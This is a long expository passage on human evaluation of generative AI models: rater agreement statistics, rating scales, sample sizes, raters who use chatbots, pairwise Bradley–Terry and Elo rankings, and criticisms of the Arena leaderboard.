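Percentage agreement is easy to calculate but hard to interpret, because raters who answer at random will also agree sometimes. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this by comparing the disagreement that occurred, D_o, with the disagreement expected by chance, D_e:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Suppose two raters say whether each of five houses has three chimneys.

| Picture | Rater 1 | Rater 2 |
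|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | yes |
| 4 | no | no |
| 5 | yes | no |

They disagree on one picture in five, so D_o is 0.2. Seven of the ten answers are yes and three are no. D_e is the chance that two of them, drawn at random without replacement, differ, which is 2 × 7 × 3 / (10 × 9), or 0.467. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.2/0.467, or 0.57.

Now suppose both raters had answered yes for picture 4. They would still agree on four pictures out of five, but the hat would hold nine yes answers and one no, so the expected disagreement would fall to 0.2 and alpha would be 0. When nearly every answer is the same, 80% agreement is no better than chance. An evaluator looking for a rare fault should therefore include enough faulty items in the agreement check and report the raw percentage of agreement as well.

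Alpha also works with more than two raters and with missing answers. For a five-point scale, one version replaces "same or different" with the squared difference, so a disagreement between 1 and 5 counts sixteen times as much as one between 4 and 5. *KαLOS finds Consensus* (Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst, 2026) gives a conventional reading in which 0.8 or more is near-perfect agreement, 0.6 is substantial and 0.4 is moderate. A value below zero suggests a systematic fault in the instructions or the procedure.

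It is hard to predict which questions raters will agree on. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) had two researchers rate survey answers on five-point scales. They regarded polish and detail as more objective than a hunch about whether AI had written the answer, but agreement was highest for the hunch (alpha = 0.72), followed by polish (0.63) and detail (0.47).

A comparison between models can be reliable even when raters agree little on single items. In Riley and colleagues' English–Chinese data, pairs of raters often ranked the systems differently on a single document, with an average rank correlation of 0.29 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). Over all the documents both had rated, the correlation rose to 0.85. Ratings like these could be good enough for choosing between two versions of a model, but not for removing individual bad outputs.

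### Careless raters, vague criteria and differences of taste

An evaluator can't tell from a low alpha alone what caused it. They need other evidence, and should collect a few repeat ratings to help find the cause.

| Cause | Items with known answers | The same rater sees the item again | Where disagreement falls | After clearer instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Many failures | Answer often changes | Everywhere, even on easy items | Little improvement |
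| Vague criterion | Few failures | Answer may change on borderline items | Mostly on borderline items | Agreement rises |
| Taste | Few failures | Answer mostly stays the same | Between people with steady views | Little improvement |

Recomputing alpha with each rater left out in turn also helps. If alpha rises sharply without one rater, that rater is either careless or unusual, and their ratings on the known-answer items should show which.

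Raters can disagree for more than one reason at once. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports a study in which 165 crowd workers each classified 20 texts from one of 14 earlier studies. The workers disagreed more on ambiguous texts, as one would expect when the categories are unclear. But their agreement with other human coders was also low on tasks where those coders agreed well with one another, so ambiguity can't be the whole explanation. Clearer categories and better-trained raters would probably both have helped.

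If raters disagree because their tastes differ, the disagreement doesn't need fixing. Longer instructions might force agreement, but only by telling people what to like. The evaluator should report each group's ratings separately, as Basu and colleagues did by country.

### When the mean and the majority conflict

Averaging is the last step, and it can change the winner. Suppose three raters score two pictures.

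| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output A | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3.67 |
| Output B | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3.00 |

A has the higher mean even though two of the three raters prefer B, because rater 1's four-point gap outweighs the other two raters' one-point gaps. Ranking A first is reasonable if rater 1 saw a serious fault in B, but a mistake if rater 1 just likes to use the ends of the scale.

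A common correction, the z-score, subtracts each rater's average and divides by the spread of that rater's scores. Because each rater here gave only two scores, the correction makes every rater's preference the same size, and B wins. Riley and colleagues recommend z-scores only weakly, because the correction helps most in studies that ignored their other advice. In this example it would erase a real objection from rater 1. It is better to look at rater 1's other scores and ask for a reason whenever anyone gives a 1.

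Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) argue in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* that such problems undermine averaged ratings in general. They start from the economic idea of utility, the benefit a person gets from something. Averaging ratings in effect estimates a system's expected utility, and the estimate is sound only under conditions that often don't hold.

One condition is that the steps on the scale are equal. A rater who gives one output a 4 and another a 3 prefers the first, but the step from 3 to 4 may not be the same size as the step from 1 to 2. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky cite a survey in which 31 of 38 papers treated the steps as equal and only one justified doing so.

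Even when the steps on a rating scale are equal, rounding can reverse a ranking. Suppose a rater values every picture from version X at 3.9, half of version Y's at 3.1, and the other half at 4.1. X is better on average, by 3.9 to 3.6. But if the rater rounds up to whole numbers, X's pictures all get 4s and Y's get half 4s and half 5s, so Y averages 4.5 to X's 4. Rounding up can change the gap by at most one point, so reversals are mainly a risk when two versions are close in quality, which is common when a new version is a small improvement.

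Raters also use scales differently. On a scale of 0 to 100, one person may give only scores between 0 and 10, and another only scores between 90 and 100. This would be solved if raters agreed on the best and worst possible outputs and how to score them. For translation, a correct and an incorrect reference can serve as those two outputs, but nobody can produce the best possible picture of a house. If every rater scores both of the versions being compared, differences in harshness cancel out, but raters who use a wider range of scores still have more influence on the result.

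Finally, good outputs can make up for bad ones in both an average rating and a win rate. This is a problem if, for example, a company won't release any version of a model that sometimes produces offensive pictures, however good the rest are.

### Asking for a verdict on the whole system

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky propose asking raters about the systems themselves, a method they call system-level probabilistic assessment. Each rater reads several outputs from both systems, preferably for the same prompts, and then estimates from 0 to 100 the chance that system X is better than system Y. The evaluator can also ask the question in reverse and drop anyone whose two answers add up to more than 110. The evaluator then averages the estimates and tests whether the result differs from 50%.

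Ethayarajh and Jurafsky tried this with 90 crowd workers. The workers read stories written for five prompts by a human writer and by four sizes of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020. They also rated the stories from 1 to 5. Based on earlier research, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky expected larger models to beat smaller ones, the human to beat the smallest model, and the human and the largest model to do equally well.

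| First system against second | Expected result | Average estimate that the first is better | Difference in mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest model, human | Human better | 42% | −0.82 |
| Second smallest, smallest | First better | 69% | +0.64 |
| Second largest, second smallest | First better | 63% | +0.32 (not significant) |
| Largest, second largest | First better | 58% | +0.24 (not significant) |
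| Human, largest | No difference | 54% (not significant) | −0.39 |

The estimates matched all five expectations and the ratings matched two, but this is weaker evidence against ratings than it seems. The ratings pointed in the expected direction in all four cases where a difference was expected. The apparent error about the human writer was significant only at a lenient 10% threshold. That expectation came from a study in which people could not tell the two kinds of text apart, which doesn't show that they like both equally. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky say that low statistical power (the chance of detecting a real difference) can't explain the ratings' failures. But they calculated power from the differences they observed, and such a calculation should give a low figure when the result is not significant.

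The method still has a clear advantage, since the rater sees several outputs together and can notice repetition or an occasional very bad one. In a test with pictures from DALL·E, people who saw only one example from each system were oddly sure of their answers, so Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend at least four. However, a 90% chance that B is better doesn't show how much better it is, so switching to B might not be worth the trouble. The method also needs many different raters, and it doesn't show which outputs failed.

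Ratings can supply what it leaves out, and Ethayarajh and Jurafsky accept that better-designed scales work for some tasks. They recommend a continuous scale, with examples at both ends where they exist. The main annual machine-translation competition adopted 0–100 ratings in 2017, after a trial in which the ratings ranked systems much as comparisons did. Yes-or-no questions avoid the problem of unequal steps. For the houses, a company could collect checkable answers and a realism score for each picture, then ask each rater for one overall verdict at the end.

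### More items or more raters per item

With money for 1,000 ratings, a company could collect one rating for each of 1,000 prompts or twenty for each of 50. A simple model shows what is at stake when it compares the average scores of two versions. With N prompts, K ratings per prompt and R different people sharing the work equally, the variance of the measured difference, d, is roughly

$$\text{Var}(\bar d)\approx\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompts}}}{N}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{raters}}}{R}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{other}}}{NK}$$

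The σ² terms measure how much the gap between versions varies from prompt to prompt, from person to person, and for all other reasons. The budget fixes NK, so the last part stays the same. The prompt part is smallest with one rating per prompt. The rater part depends on the number of raters, so it is as large when five people share 1,000 prompts as when they share 50.

Studies of average scores mostly support one rating per item. *GENIE* found that average scores varied less from day to day with one label per item than with three labels per item on a third as many items. Riley and colleagues also recommend a single rating, although they warn that other tasks may have different sources of noise. For text-to-image models, *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) reports that a comparison of four models needed more than 100 prompts before its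 conclusions stopped changing. But alpha requires at least two ratings of an item, so some items need extra raters. Hosking and colleagues, for example, collected five additional annotations for 200 random pairs.

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. In their simulations, about 1,000 ratings could be enough, but usually with more than ten raters per item. The conclusions differ mainly because the studies measured different things. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, explain that more items help when the goal is to match the majority's answer, and more raters help when the goal is to capture the range of opinion. For example, a single rating can't show that half the public finds a picture offensive.

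Either kind of advice can lead to too small a budget if it assumes that every rating is independent. A harsh rater is harsh on every item, so 200 ratings from that person contain less information than 200 from different people. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, using datasets that record who gave each rating. In one, 123 people each judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. In another, groups of people judged the toxicity of social media comments in batches of 20.

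In the simulations, one model answered as the human raters did, and the other was a copy in which 30% of the answers were random. The table shows how many human ratings it took to detect the difference between the two, with the number per item in brackets.

| Data and measure | Ignoring who gave each rating | Tracking raters across items |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations, match with the most common answer | 5,000 (40) | 5,000 (40) |
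| Conversations, match with the spread of answers | 1,000 (40) | 1,000 (100) |
| Comments, match with the most common answer | 500 (1) | 2,500 (1) |
| Comments, match with the spread of answers | 500 (9) | 1,000 (20) |

Tracking raters raised the total number of ratings needed for the comments and the number of raters needed per item for both measures of spread. The top row does not show that the result also weakened, with the p-value rising from 0.019 to 0.045, close to the usual limit of 0.05. When only 20% of the answers in the conversation data were random, matching the most common answer revealed the difference with 25,000 ratings if the analysis ignored who gave each one, but even 50,000 were not enough if it tracked raters.

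Other studies can't use these figures directly to decide how many ratings to collect, because the simulated models were meant to reproduce human labels, whereas a company rating pictures of houses wants to know which model's pictures people score higher. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) also gives minimums ranging from 200 to 20,000 ratings, depending on the dataset and measure. An evaluator should still record who gave each rating, spread the work over many people, and use a pilot to estimate how many ratings are needed. When comparing two average scores, I would be wary of collecting ten ratings per picture before covering a wide range of prompts.

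### Errors that confident writing hides

More raters will not correct a mistake that most of them make. Hosking and colleagues tested for such a mistake by adding hidden instructions that made language models write either assertively or cautiously. Crowd workers then looked for errors, and the researchers checked 300 examples themselves to estimate the true error rates. The workers missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them in assertive text. They reported more factual errors in cautious text than in ordinary answers, although the researchers found fewer. The researchers knew what they were testing, so their checks were not strictly unbiased, but the gap is a strong reason to be careful about using crowd ratings to measure accuracy.

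Other studies found similar effects. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), scores stayed mostly positive even when answers were biased, contradictory or out of date, and raters were less likely to check details once an answer seemed useful. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), participants read texts about artificial sweeteners either in the original or after a long chain of AI rewrites. They rated the rewritten texts 0.5 to 1 point more credible on a seven-point scale. That study measured perceived credibility, not how many errors readers missed, so it supports only part of the argument.

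Evaluators can estimate the size of the problem by planting errors. Suppose raters flag 20% of version A's answers as false. On test items written in the same tone, they catch half of the planted errors and wrongly flag 5% of the correct answers. The true share of false answers is then about

$$\frac{0.20-0.05}{0.50-0.05}=0.33$$

If version B makes as many errors as A but writes more assertively, raters might catch only 40% of them. They would flag about 17% of B's answers, and B would appear more accurate than A. The planted errors therefore have to match each version's tone. When accuracy matters a lot, it is safer to pay people with the relevant knowledge to check each claim against a source.

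### Raters who use AI

A rater can also pass the question to a chatbot, so that the evaluator unknowingly collects a model's opinion. The best direct evidence suggests that this is rare on Prolific. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, linked the ChatGPT histories of 408 workers to 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. ChatGPT had contributed to 1% of the submissions, with no detectable increase over time. The true rate of AI use could be higher, because most of these workers also used other AI services, or lower, because they all used ChatGPT at least weekly and the average worker may not.

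Participants also use AI on rating tasks. About half of the AI-assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, but Prolific's optional detector screens only open-ended questions. Researchers paid for 99.6% of the assisted submissions. These included all 60 that had a payment decision and had used AI even though the instructions banned it.

The choice of platform matters a great deal. In mid-2025, Xu and Malkin ran the same short survey on Prolific and on Amazon Mechanical Turk, with about 50 people on each. Based on copying and pasting and on what participants admitted, they suspected AI use by 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk. The samples were small and the AI use was not confirmed, but the difference is large. Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced suspected AI use, but 29% of the responses were then poor, such as "yes" in answer to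 an open question.

AI use is harder to detect in ratings than in written answers, because a click on "4" leaves no pasted text or writing style to check. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers, and 44 had noticed AI use. Their most common clues were an AI-like style and unusually fast completion. Speed is a doubtful clue, since the suspected AI users in Xu and Malkin's study took longer than the others, although the difference was not statistically significant. Comprehension questions worked better in that study, where 67% of suspected AI users answered correctly, compared with 91% of the rest. Chatbots answer such questions easily, so these participants had probably clicked through the multiple-choice part themselves without reading it.

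Sehgal and colleagues found that 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. They recommend vetting workers over many studies as well as checking single responses, and extending those checks to choices and ratings. Equal workloads also limit the damage. If twenty people each provide 5% of the ratings, one who sends every picture to a chatbot can affect only that 5%. On a platform with no limit, the same person might supply half the data.

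## Comparing outputs in pairs and ranking models

Harsh and lenient raters give different scores to the same picture, but they may still agree on which of two pictures is better. Pairwise preference relies on this and avoids differences in how raters use a scale. An evaluator comparing two versions of a model can just report the win rate, but ranking a dozen models from thousands of wins and losses requires assumptions about raters' preferences.

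### Setting up the votes

The evaluator samples prompts that represent the intended use, generates an output from each model for every prompt, and removes differences between outputs that are irrelevant to the question. In *Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies*, Grötschla, Solak and colleagues (2025) compared 12 music generators, some of which make whole songs and others only short clips. They cut every output to ten seconds of instrumental music. From longer tracks they took the ten seconds with the highest average energy, to avoid silent passages.

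Each prompt combined three tags, such as genre, instrument and mood. For each of 100 prompts, the researchers paired every model's clip with every other model's clip and with a real recording that had the same tags. The 13 sources, including the real recordings, make 78 pairs per prompt, so the researchers needed 7,800 comparisons to measure which clips people preferred. They used another 7,800 to measure consistency, meaning which clip fitted the tags better. More than 2,500 people on Prolific answered three questions of each kind in random order, along with a check that paired a good recording with static noise.

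Voters shouldn't know which model made which output, because some would vote for a famous name. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site reveals the names after each vote and counts only votes cast before the names appear. The evaluator should also put each model on the left about half the time. If people choose the left-hand picture 53% of the time when two pictures are equally good, a model that is always on the left will seem slightly better than an identical one on the right, and more votes will make this error look more certain.

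In the music study, listeners preferred music from two versions of Suno and one of Udio, all commercial models, to the real recordings. This result applies to listeners aged 18 to 34 who use streaming services, and to ten-second clips, which are too short to show whether a piece develops or just repeats itself.

### From votes to scores

Most rankings of this kind use the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each competitor i a single strength, s, and assumes that i's chance of beating j is its share of their combined strength:

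$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{s_i}{s_i+s_j}$$

The odds that i beats j are then s_i to s_j, and odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If A beats B with odds of 3 to 2, and B beats C with the same odds, then A should beat C with odds of 9 to 4, or 69% of the time. The model therefore predicts results for pairs that nobody has compared, so a leaderboard can rank hundreds of models without votes on every pair.

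Sums are easier to handle than products, so statisticians write each strength as a power of e, with s_i = e^θ_i. The logarithm of the odds is then a simple difference:

$$\ln\frac{P(i\text{ beats }j)}{P(j\text{ beats }i)}=\theta_i-\theta_j,\qquad P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j)}}$$

To fit the model, software looks for the values of θ that make the actual votes most probable. If w_ij is the number of times i beat j, it maximises

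$$\sum_{i\neq j}w_{ij}\,\ln P(i\text{ beats }j)$$

Setting the derivative for each θ to zero gives a condition that is easy to interpret, where n_ij is the number of comparisons between i and j:

$$\sum_{j}n_{ij}\,P(i\text{ beats }j)=\sum_{j}w_{ij}$$

Each competitor's predicted number of wins must equal its actual number, but the predictions for individual pairs can still be wrong.

Elo scores, which come from chess, put the same quantities on another scale. Multiplying θ by 400/ln 10 (about 173.7) and adding a constant gives a score R, with

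$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_j-R_i)/400}}$$

A 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a comparison. Adding the same constant to every model's score doesn't change the predictions, so a score of 1,500 means nothing without the other models' scores.

Chess organisations update Elo scores after every game. The winner gains K(1 − P) points, where K is a fixed step size and P is the winner's chance of winning based on the old scores, so an upset moves the scores more than an expected result. Recent games count for more, which makes sense for chess players, who may improve, but not for a fixed set of music clips. Grötschla and colleagues therefore shuffled their comparisons 10,000 times and averaged the resulting scores. This removes the effect of order but doesn't show how much the scores would change with different listeners. Arena avoids the order effect by fitting the Bradley–Terry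 model to all the votes together.

### When no score fits

A single score per model cannot represent a cycle. Suppose 100 people compare each pair of three image models, with these results.

| Pair | Actual result | Bradley–Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | A wins 70% | A wins 58% |
| B against C | B wins 60% | B wins 48% |
| C against A | C wins 55% | C wins 43% |

A has 115 wins in total, C has 95 and B has 90. With scores set to average 1,000, the fit gives A about 1,035 points, C 988 and B 977. This ranks C above B although voters preferred B to C, and A above C although voters preferred C to A. The order A, B, C would match two of the three results, but no set of scores could match all three.

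Cycles can arise even when every voter has a consistent ranking. If a third of the voters rank the models A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. A mixture of prompts can have the same effect if each model is good at something different. With only a few models, an evaluator should print the table of win rates beside the scores and investigate any pair whose win rate is far from the one predicted by the scores.

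Uneven numbers of votes can also distort a ranking. Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes how researchers fitted several rating systems to part of a set of crowdsourced votes, checked the rankings against the rest, and looked at whether they agreed with the pairwise results. Glicko, which some e-sports use to rank players, was the most consistent, especially when the numbers of comparisons were uneven. Bradley–Terry could be accurate too, but only when comparisons were spread evenly across models. Arena started giving less weight to common pairings in July 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). The change should reduce the imbalance but widen the error margins.

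### What to do with ties

The basic Bradley–Terry model does not allow ties. An evaluator can forbid them, drop them, or count each as half a win for both sides. Grötschla and colleagues forbade them, so a listener with no preference had to guess. Since such guesses split about evenly, they affect the win rate much as half-wins would.

Dropping ties makes models look further apart. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, analysed data from Chatbot Arena (now Arena's text comparisons). Among pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes, the median share of ties was 11.4%. It rose to 21.1% among pairs whose win rate was within ten percentage points of 50%. Ties are more common between closely matched models, so dropping them discards evidence that the models are similar.

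The effect is visible on Arena's boards. With ties included, the first and fourth models on the text board were 19 points apart, at 1,526 and 1,507. Without ties, they were 24 points apart, at 1,550 and 1,526, although the two snapshots may be from different days.

BigCodeArena, a site where people compare generated programs, lets voters answer "both bad". Lee discarded these votes along with the ties. That is reasonable for estimating which model wins, but only the "both bad" votes show whether either output was usable, so a company should count them separately.

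### How many votes a comparison needs

The preference margin, δ, is the win rate minus one half. With n independent decisive votes, the observed win rate typically differs from the true one by about 1/(2√n), its standard error. For a result to be significant at the usual 5% level, it must be at least 1.96 standard errors from 50%. For a 90% chance of reaching that line, the true win rate has to be another 1.28 standard errors beyond it. Solving for n gives the formula that Lee recommends:

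$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+1.28)^2}{4\delta^2}\approx\frac{2.63}{\delta^2}$$

Halving the margin quadruples the number of votes.

| Lead in Elo points | Win rate | Decisive votes between the two models |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64% | 134 |
| 56 | 58% | 411 |
| 42 | 56% | 731 |
| 26 | 53.7% | about 1,900 |
| 7 | 51.0% | about 26,000 |
| 2 | 50.3% | over 300,000 |
| 1 | 50.1% | about 1.3 million |

The company whose version B won 58% of comparisons would need 411 votes that aren't ties to detect a lead of that size reliably. If a fifth of all votes are ties, it would need to collect about 514.

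Most comparisons on public leaderboards fall in the lower half of this table. On 22 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led the text board of Arena (2026) with 1,527 points, seven more than Gemini 4 Argon. Third and fourth place were tied, and only 26 points separated first from tenth. In the software category, the leader was ahead by one point. That category had about 3.1 million votes, but they were spread across 427 models (Arena, 2026).

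A ranking can do with fewer direct votes than the table suggests because the Bradley–Terry model also uses each model's results against everyone else. For a model with n votes against opponents of similar strength, the 95% margin of error is roughly

$$1.96\times173.7\times\frac{2}{\sqrt{n}}\approx\frac{681}{\sqrt{n}}\text{ points}$$

In the snapshot with ties included, the leader scored four points higher than the second model. The leader's score had a margin of error of 10 points from 4,273 votes, and the second model's had a margin of 5 points from 20,779 votes, much as the formula predicts. The margin of error for the difference between two independent scores is the square root of the sum of their squared margins, here about 11 points, so the votes did not show which model was better.

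Since November 2025, Arena has shown this uncertainty as a rank spread beside each rank. To find a model's best possible rank, Arena assumes that the model's true score is at the top of its error margin and that every other model's is at the bottom. The worst possible rank comes from the opposite assumption. The top two models in the snapshot both had a spread of 1 to 3, and the third had a spread of 1 to 8. The method is cautious enough to treat the first and third models as tied, even though the third was 15 points behind and the margin of error for that difference was about 12.

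### Planning with a small pilot

Lee suggests collecting 30 to 100 decisive votes first, estimating δ from them, and using the formula to check whether the full study is feasible. In his example, a model wins 56% of 50 votes, so the full study needs about 731 votes.

But 50 votes give a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 70%. At 70% the study would need only 66 votes, and at 50% no number would be enough. A company should instead decide what win rate would justify switching. If it would pay for version B only at a win rate of 55% or more, it needs about 1,050 votes whatever the pilot shows. The pilot is still useful for estimating the share of ties and finding any faults in the instructions.

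A study that finds no significant difference has not shown that the models are equal. With 500 decisive votes, it has a 90% chance of detecting a true win rate of about 57%, and a lower chance if the true rate is closer to 50%. Lee recommends reporting this detectable margin alongside the win rate.

The formula also assumes that votes are independent. Lee calculated what happens if every vote shares a slight correlation, ρ, with every other vote. To match n₀ independent votes, the study then needs

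$$n=\frac{n_0(1-\rho)}{1-n_0\rho}$$

When a large margin requires 26 independent votes, a correlation of 0.01 between votes raises the number only to 34. For a 55% win rate, even a correlation of 0.001 makes the target unreachable, because votes with that correlation never provide more information than 1,000 independent votes, however many are collected.

That is an extreme case, and Lee found almost no effect from correlation within prompts on Chatbot Arena. However, over 99.9% of the prompts for a given pair of models appeared only once, so there was almost nothing to correlate. The check also did not cover repeated votes by one person. A company that pays 20 people to cast 50 votes each should treat its 1,000 votes as fewer than 1,000 independent ones, just as 200 ratings from one harsh rater are less informative than 200 from different people.

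### Close contests in chat, images and code

Lee also looked at how often real comparisons are close, which he defined as a win rate between 40% and 60%.

| Data | Comparisons | Close ones | Median margin among the close ones | Votes needed at that margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 34 pairs of models, at least 200 decisive votes each | 6 (18%) | 0.072 | 506 |
| MT-Bench, a fixed set of chat tasks | 15 pairs of models | 3 (20%) | 0.037 | 1,878 |
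| Pick-a-Pic, generated images | 5,016 pairs on single prompts, at least 10 decisive votes each | 710 (14%) | 0.045 | about 1,300 |
| BigCodeArena | 66 pairs of models, at least 10 decisive votes each | 27 (41%) | 0.049 | about 1,100 |

The last two figures come from applying the formula to Lee's margins. He reports about 1,600 and 1,364, which fit a target of 95% power better than the stated 90%.

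Lee treats the high share of close contests in code as a sign that programs are hard to compare even when people can run them. The data don't support much of a comparison between fields, because six pairs out of 34 is a small sample and a win rate from ten votes is very rough. With ten votes, the win rate between two equally good models will fall outside the 40–60% range about a third of the time, and the win rate of a model that truly wins 65% of contests will often fall inside it.

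The median pair on Chatbot Arena had a margin of 0.321, or a win rate of 82%, and needed only 26 votes. Such lopsided pairs are easy to find when the list includes weak models, but they rarely matter to a buyer. In November 2026, the top model on Arena's text leaderboard had an expected win rate of only 53.7% against the tenth, which is close by Lee's definition.

### Open-ended or curated prompts

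Lee advises companies to use varied, open-ended prompts to predict how a model will do in real use, and a curated set to rank versions on a limited budget. With curated tasks, the winner should change less from prompt to prompt. For pairs of models in both datasets, the variance between prompts was about 1.5 times higher on the open-ended Chatbot Arena than on the curated MT-Bench.

His evidence that this makes differences easier to detect is mixed. MT-Bench separated models more clearly than Chatbot Arena in random samples of 50 votes, but its median margin across all pairs was slightly smaller (0.285 versus 0.321). His other warning, that a margin from curated prompts may not carry over to open-ended ones, is safer to rely on. A company that uses results from a curated test set to plan a customer trial could easily collect too few votes.

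Another way to save money would be to find the prompts that separate the models best and collect the remaining votes on those. Lee proves that when the differences are spread evenly over all kinds of prompt, no such scheme improves much on sampling prompts in their natural proportions. When he replayed past votes, the scheme brought no gain on Chatbot Arena and raised the average chance of detecting a difference on MT-Bench from 6.7% to 8.1%. Choosing prompts for their large differences also produces a win rate that isn't the one customers would experience.

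### Correcting for position, style and context

Randomising sides removes position bias from an average. When the design leaves a bias in the data, the evaluator can estimate it by adding a term to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$\ln\frac{P(i\text{ beats }j)}{P(j\text{ beats }i)}=\theta_i-\theta_j+\beta x$$

Here x is a feature of the comparison other than which models took part, and β is its estimated effect. For position, x could be 1 when model i's output is on the left and −1 when it is on the right.

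In May 2026, Arena added two terms to the statistical model behind its rankings to account for biases in a new set of votes. It had begun turning a tenth of its ordinary chats, in which a user talks to one model, into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. Voters in these comparisons favoured the left-hand answer. They also favoured models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation, perhaps because a similar style made the chat feel continuous.

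Style control works in the same way. *Arena-Rank*, the public version of the leaderboard code from LMArena (now Arena), includes an extension of the Bradley–Terry model for this purpose. Suppose version B wins 56% of comparisons but usually writes longer answers, and voters choose the longer of two equally good answers 56% of the time. Correcting for length removes nearly all of B's lead.

The correction removes a bias if B's answers are longer because of padding, but if they include a useful example that A leaves out, it removes part of what made B better. An evaluator can't tell which is happening from the votes alone, and so should publish results with and without the correction. Arena offers a text leaderboard without style control. The effect of style can also vary with the task. In August 2025, Arena found that style affected votes on web-search answers differently from votes on ordinary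 chat, and it went back to the plain Bradley–Terry model for the search leaderboard while it studied the difference.

Style control can't correct for confident mistakes. If most voters don't notice a false statement, the model that made it can still win their sincere votes. In July 2026, Arena launched a separate leaderboard that accounts for factual accuracy as well as preference.

### Which prompts and whose votes

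A win rate is an average over prompts, so a change in the prompts can change the winner. To give popular prompts less weight, Arena limits the number of votes it keeps on the most frequent 0.5%, which removes about a tenth of all votes. It also publishes separate rankings for different kinds of prompt, including an "expert" category that covers 5.5% of the total. Comparisons that start mid-chat tend to involve longer, harder requests and more coding, so including them in 2026 changed what the overall score measures.

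Who votes also matters. Arena's video comparisons originally ran on the chat service Discord, where people could vote on videos that others had requested. They now run on Arena's website, and since March 2026 only the person who wrote the prompt can vote. That person knows what they wanted, so their votes probably better reflect how consistent the video is with the prompt. Someone who didn't write the prompt may be a better judge of whether the video appeals to strangers, which an advertiser would want to know.

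Arena's voters choose to visit a website for comparing AI models, so they aren't a random sample of the public, and they write whatever prompts they like. The textbook publisher would learn more from a few hundred votes by geography teachers on prompts from its own books than from a seven-point lead on a public leaderboard.

### What critics found wrong with Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that companies tested models privately on Arena and published only selected scores. It also reports that makers of proprietary models got far more data from the site than open-source developers did, and argues that this extra data lets companies tune their models to Arena's voters. According to the paper, Arena also removed many models from comparisons without telling their developers, which made the rankings less reliable.

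Selective reporting inflates scores even when every vote is honest. Suppose a company tests ten equally good variants of a model, each with a margin of error of 10 points, and publishes only the highest score. On average, luck alone will put that score about 8 points above the true one, an advantage that a competitor testing a single variant doesn't get. In November 2026, the gap between first and second place on the text leaderboard was smaller than that.

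Arena now openly describes private testing in its *FAQ*. Companies submit varying numbers of unreleased models under code names, and a score appears on the public board only if the company releases that model and it meets Arena's policy. Arena argues that companies would otherwise choose among variants privately, and that its site lets the public influence the choice. This is a fair defence of the testing but not of the published scores, because readers still don't see how many variants each company rejected.

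As a partial remedy, since September 2025 Arena has labeled a model's score "preliminary" if the model took part anonymously before its release. The label stays until enough new votes come in, which should gradually correct a score that was high by luck. Arena also points readers to a public list of the models it retires, and in April 2026 it released the full history of its leaderboards.

The concern about tuning is harder to answer. In October, Arena (2026) described training FLUX.2-dev, an image model, on 5 million of Arena's pairwise votes combined with written criteria. The model rose to second place on Arena's live text-to-image leaderboard. Its images may have improved, or it may have learned the tastes of Arena's voters. Either change could raise its rank on that leaderboard, so an evaluator would need votes from different people on different prompts to tell which happened.

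### How few votes can change the order

When two models have close scores, a small number of votes can reverse their order. In the Bradley–Terry fit, one more win over an equal opponent raises a model's score by roughly 347/n points, where n is its total number of votes. The leader in the Arena snapshot had 4,273 votes and a lead of four points. Removing about 50 of its wins, just over 1% of its votes, would erase that lead. Arena's weights would change the exact number of wins but not its general size.

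This is expected when the margin of error is much larger than the lead, and it is a good reason to ignore such leads. Deliberate manipulation is more serious because repeated votes for one model create an error that doesn't average out. Fifty extra wins would be enough to open a four-point gap, though the same shift would take nearly 1,000 for one top-ten model that had 84,375 votes.

To cheat, a voter has to know which model wrote which answer, and the crudest way to find out is to ask the model. Arena removes conversations in which users try to make a model reveal its identity, which account for less than 4% of votes. It also looks for people with statistically abnormal voting patterns and has discarded their votes since September 2025. Neither filter would reliably catch a voter who recognises a model by phrases it often uses and votes normally the rest of the time. Cheating is less of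 a risk for a company that runs its own study, because it chooses the voters, assigns the pairs and can limit each person to a few dozen votes.

### Income from the companies it ranks

Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and is now a business. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that its annualised revenue reached $100 million in June 2026, more than three times the December figure. The revenue comes from selling detailed performance analysis to AI developers and other companies. Customers pay according to how much they use, so revenue could fall quickly if they tested less.

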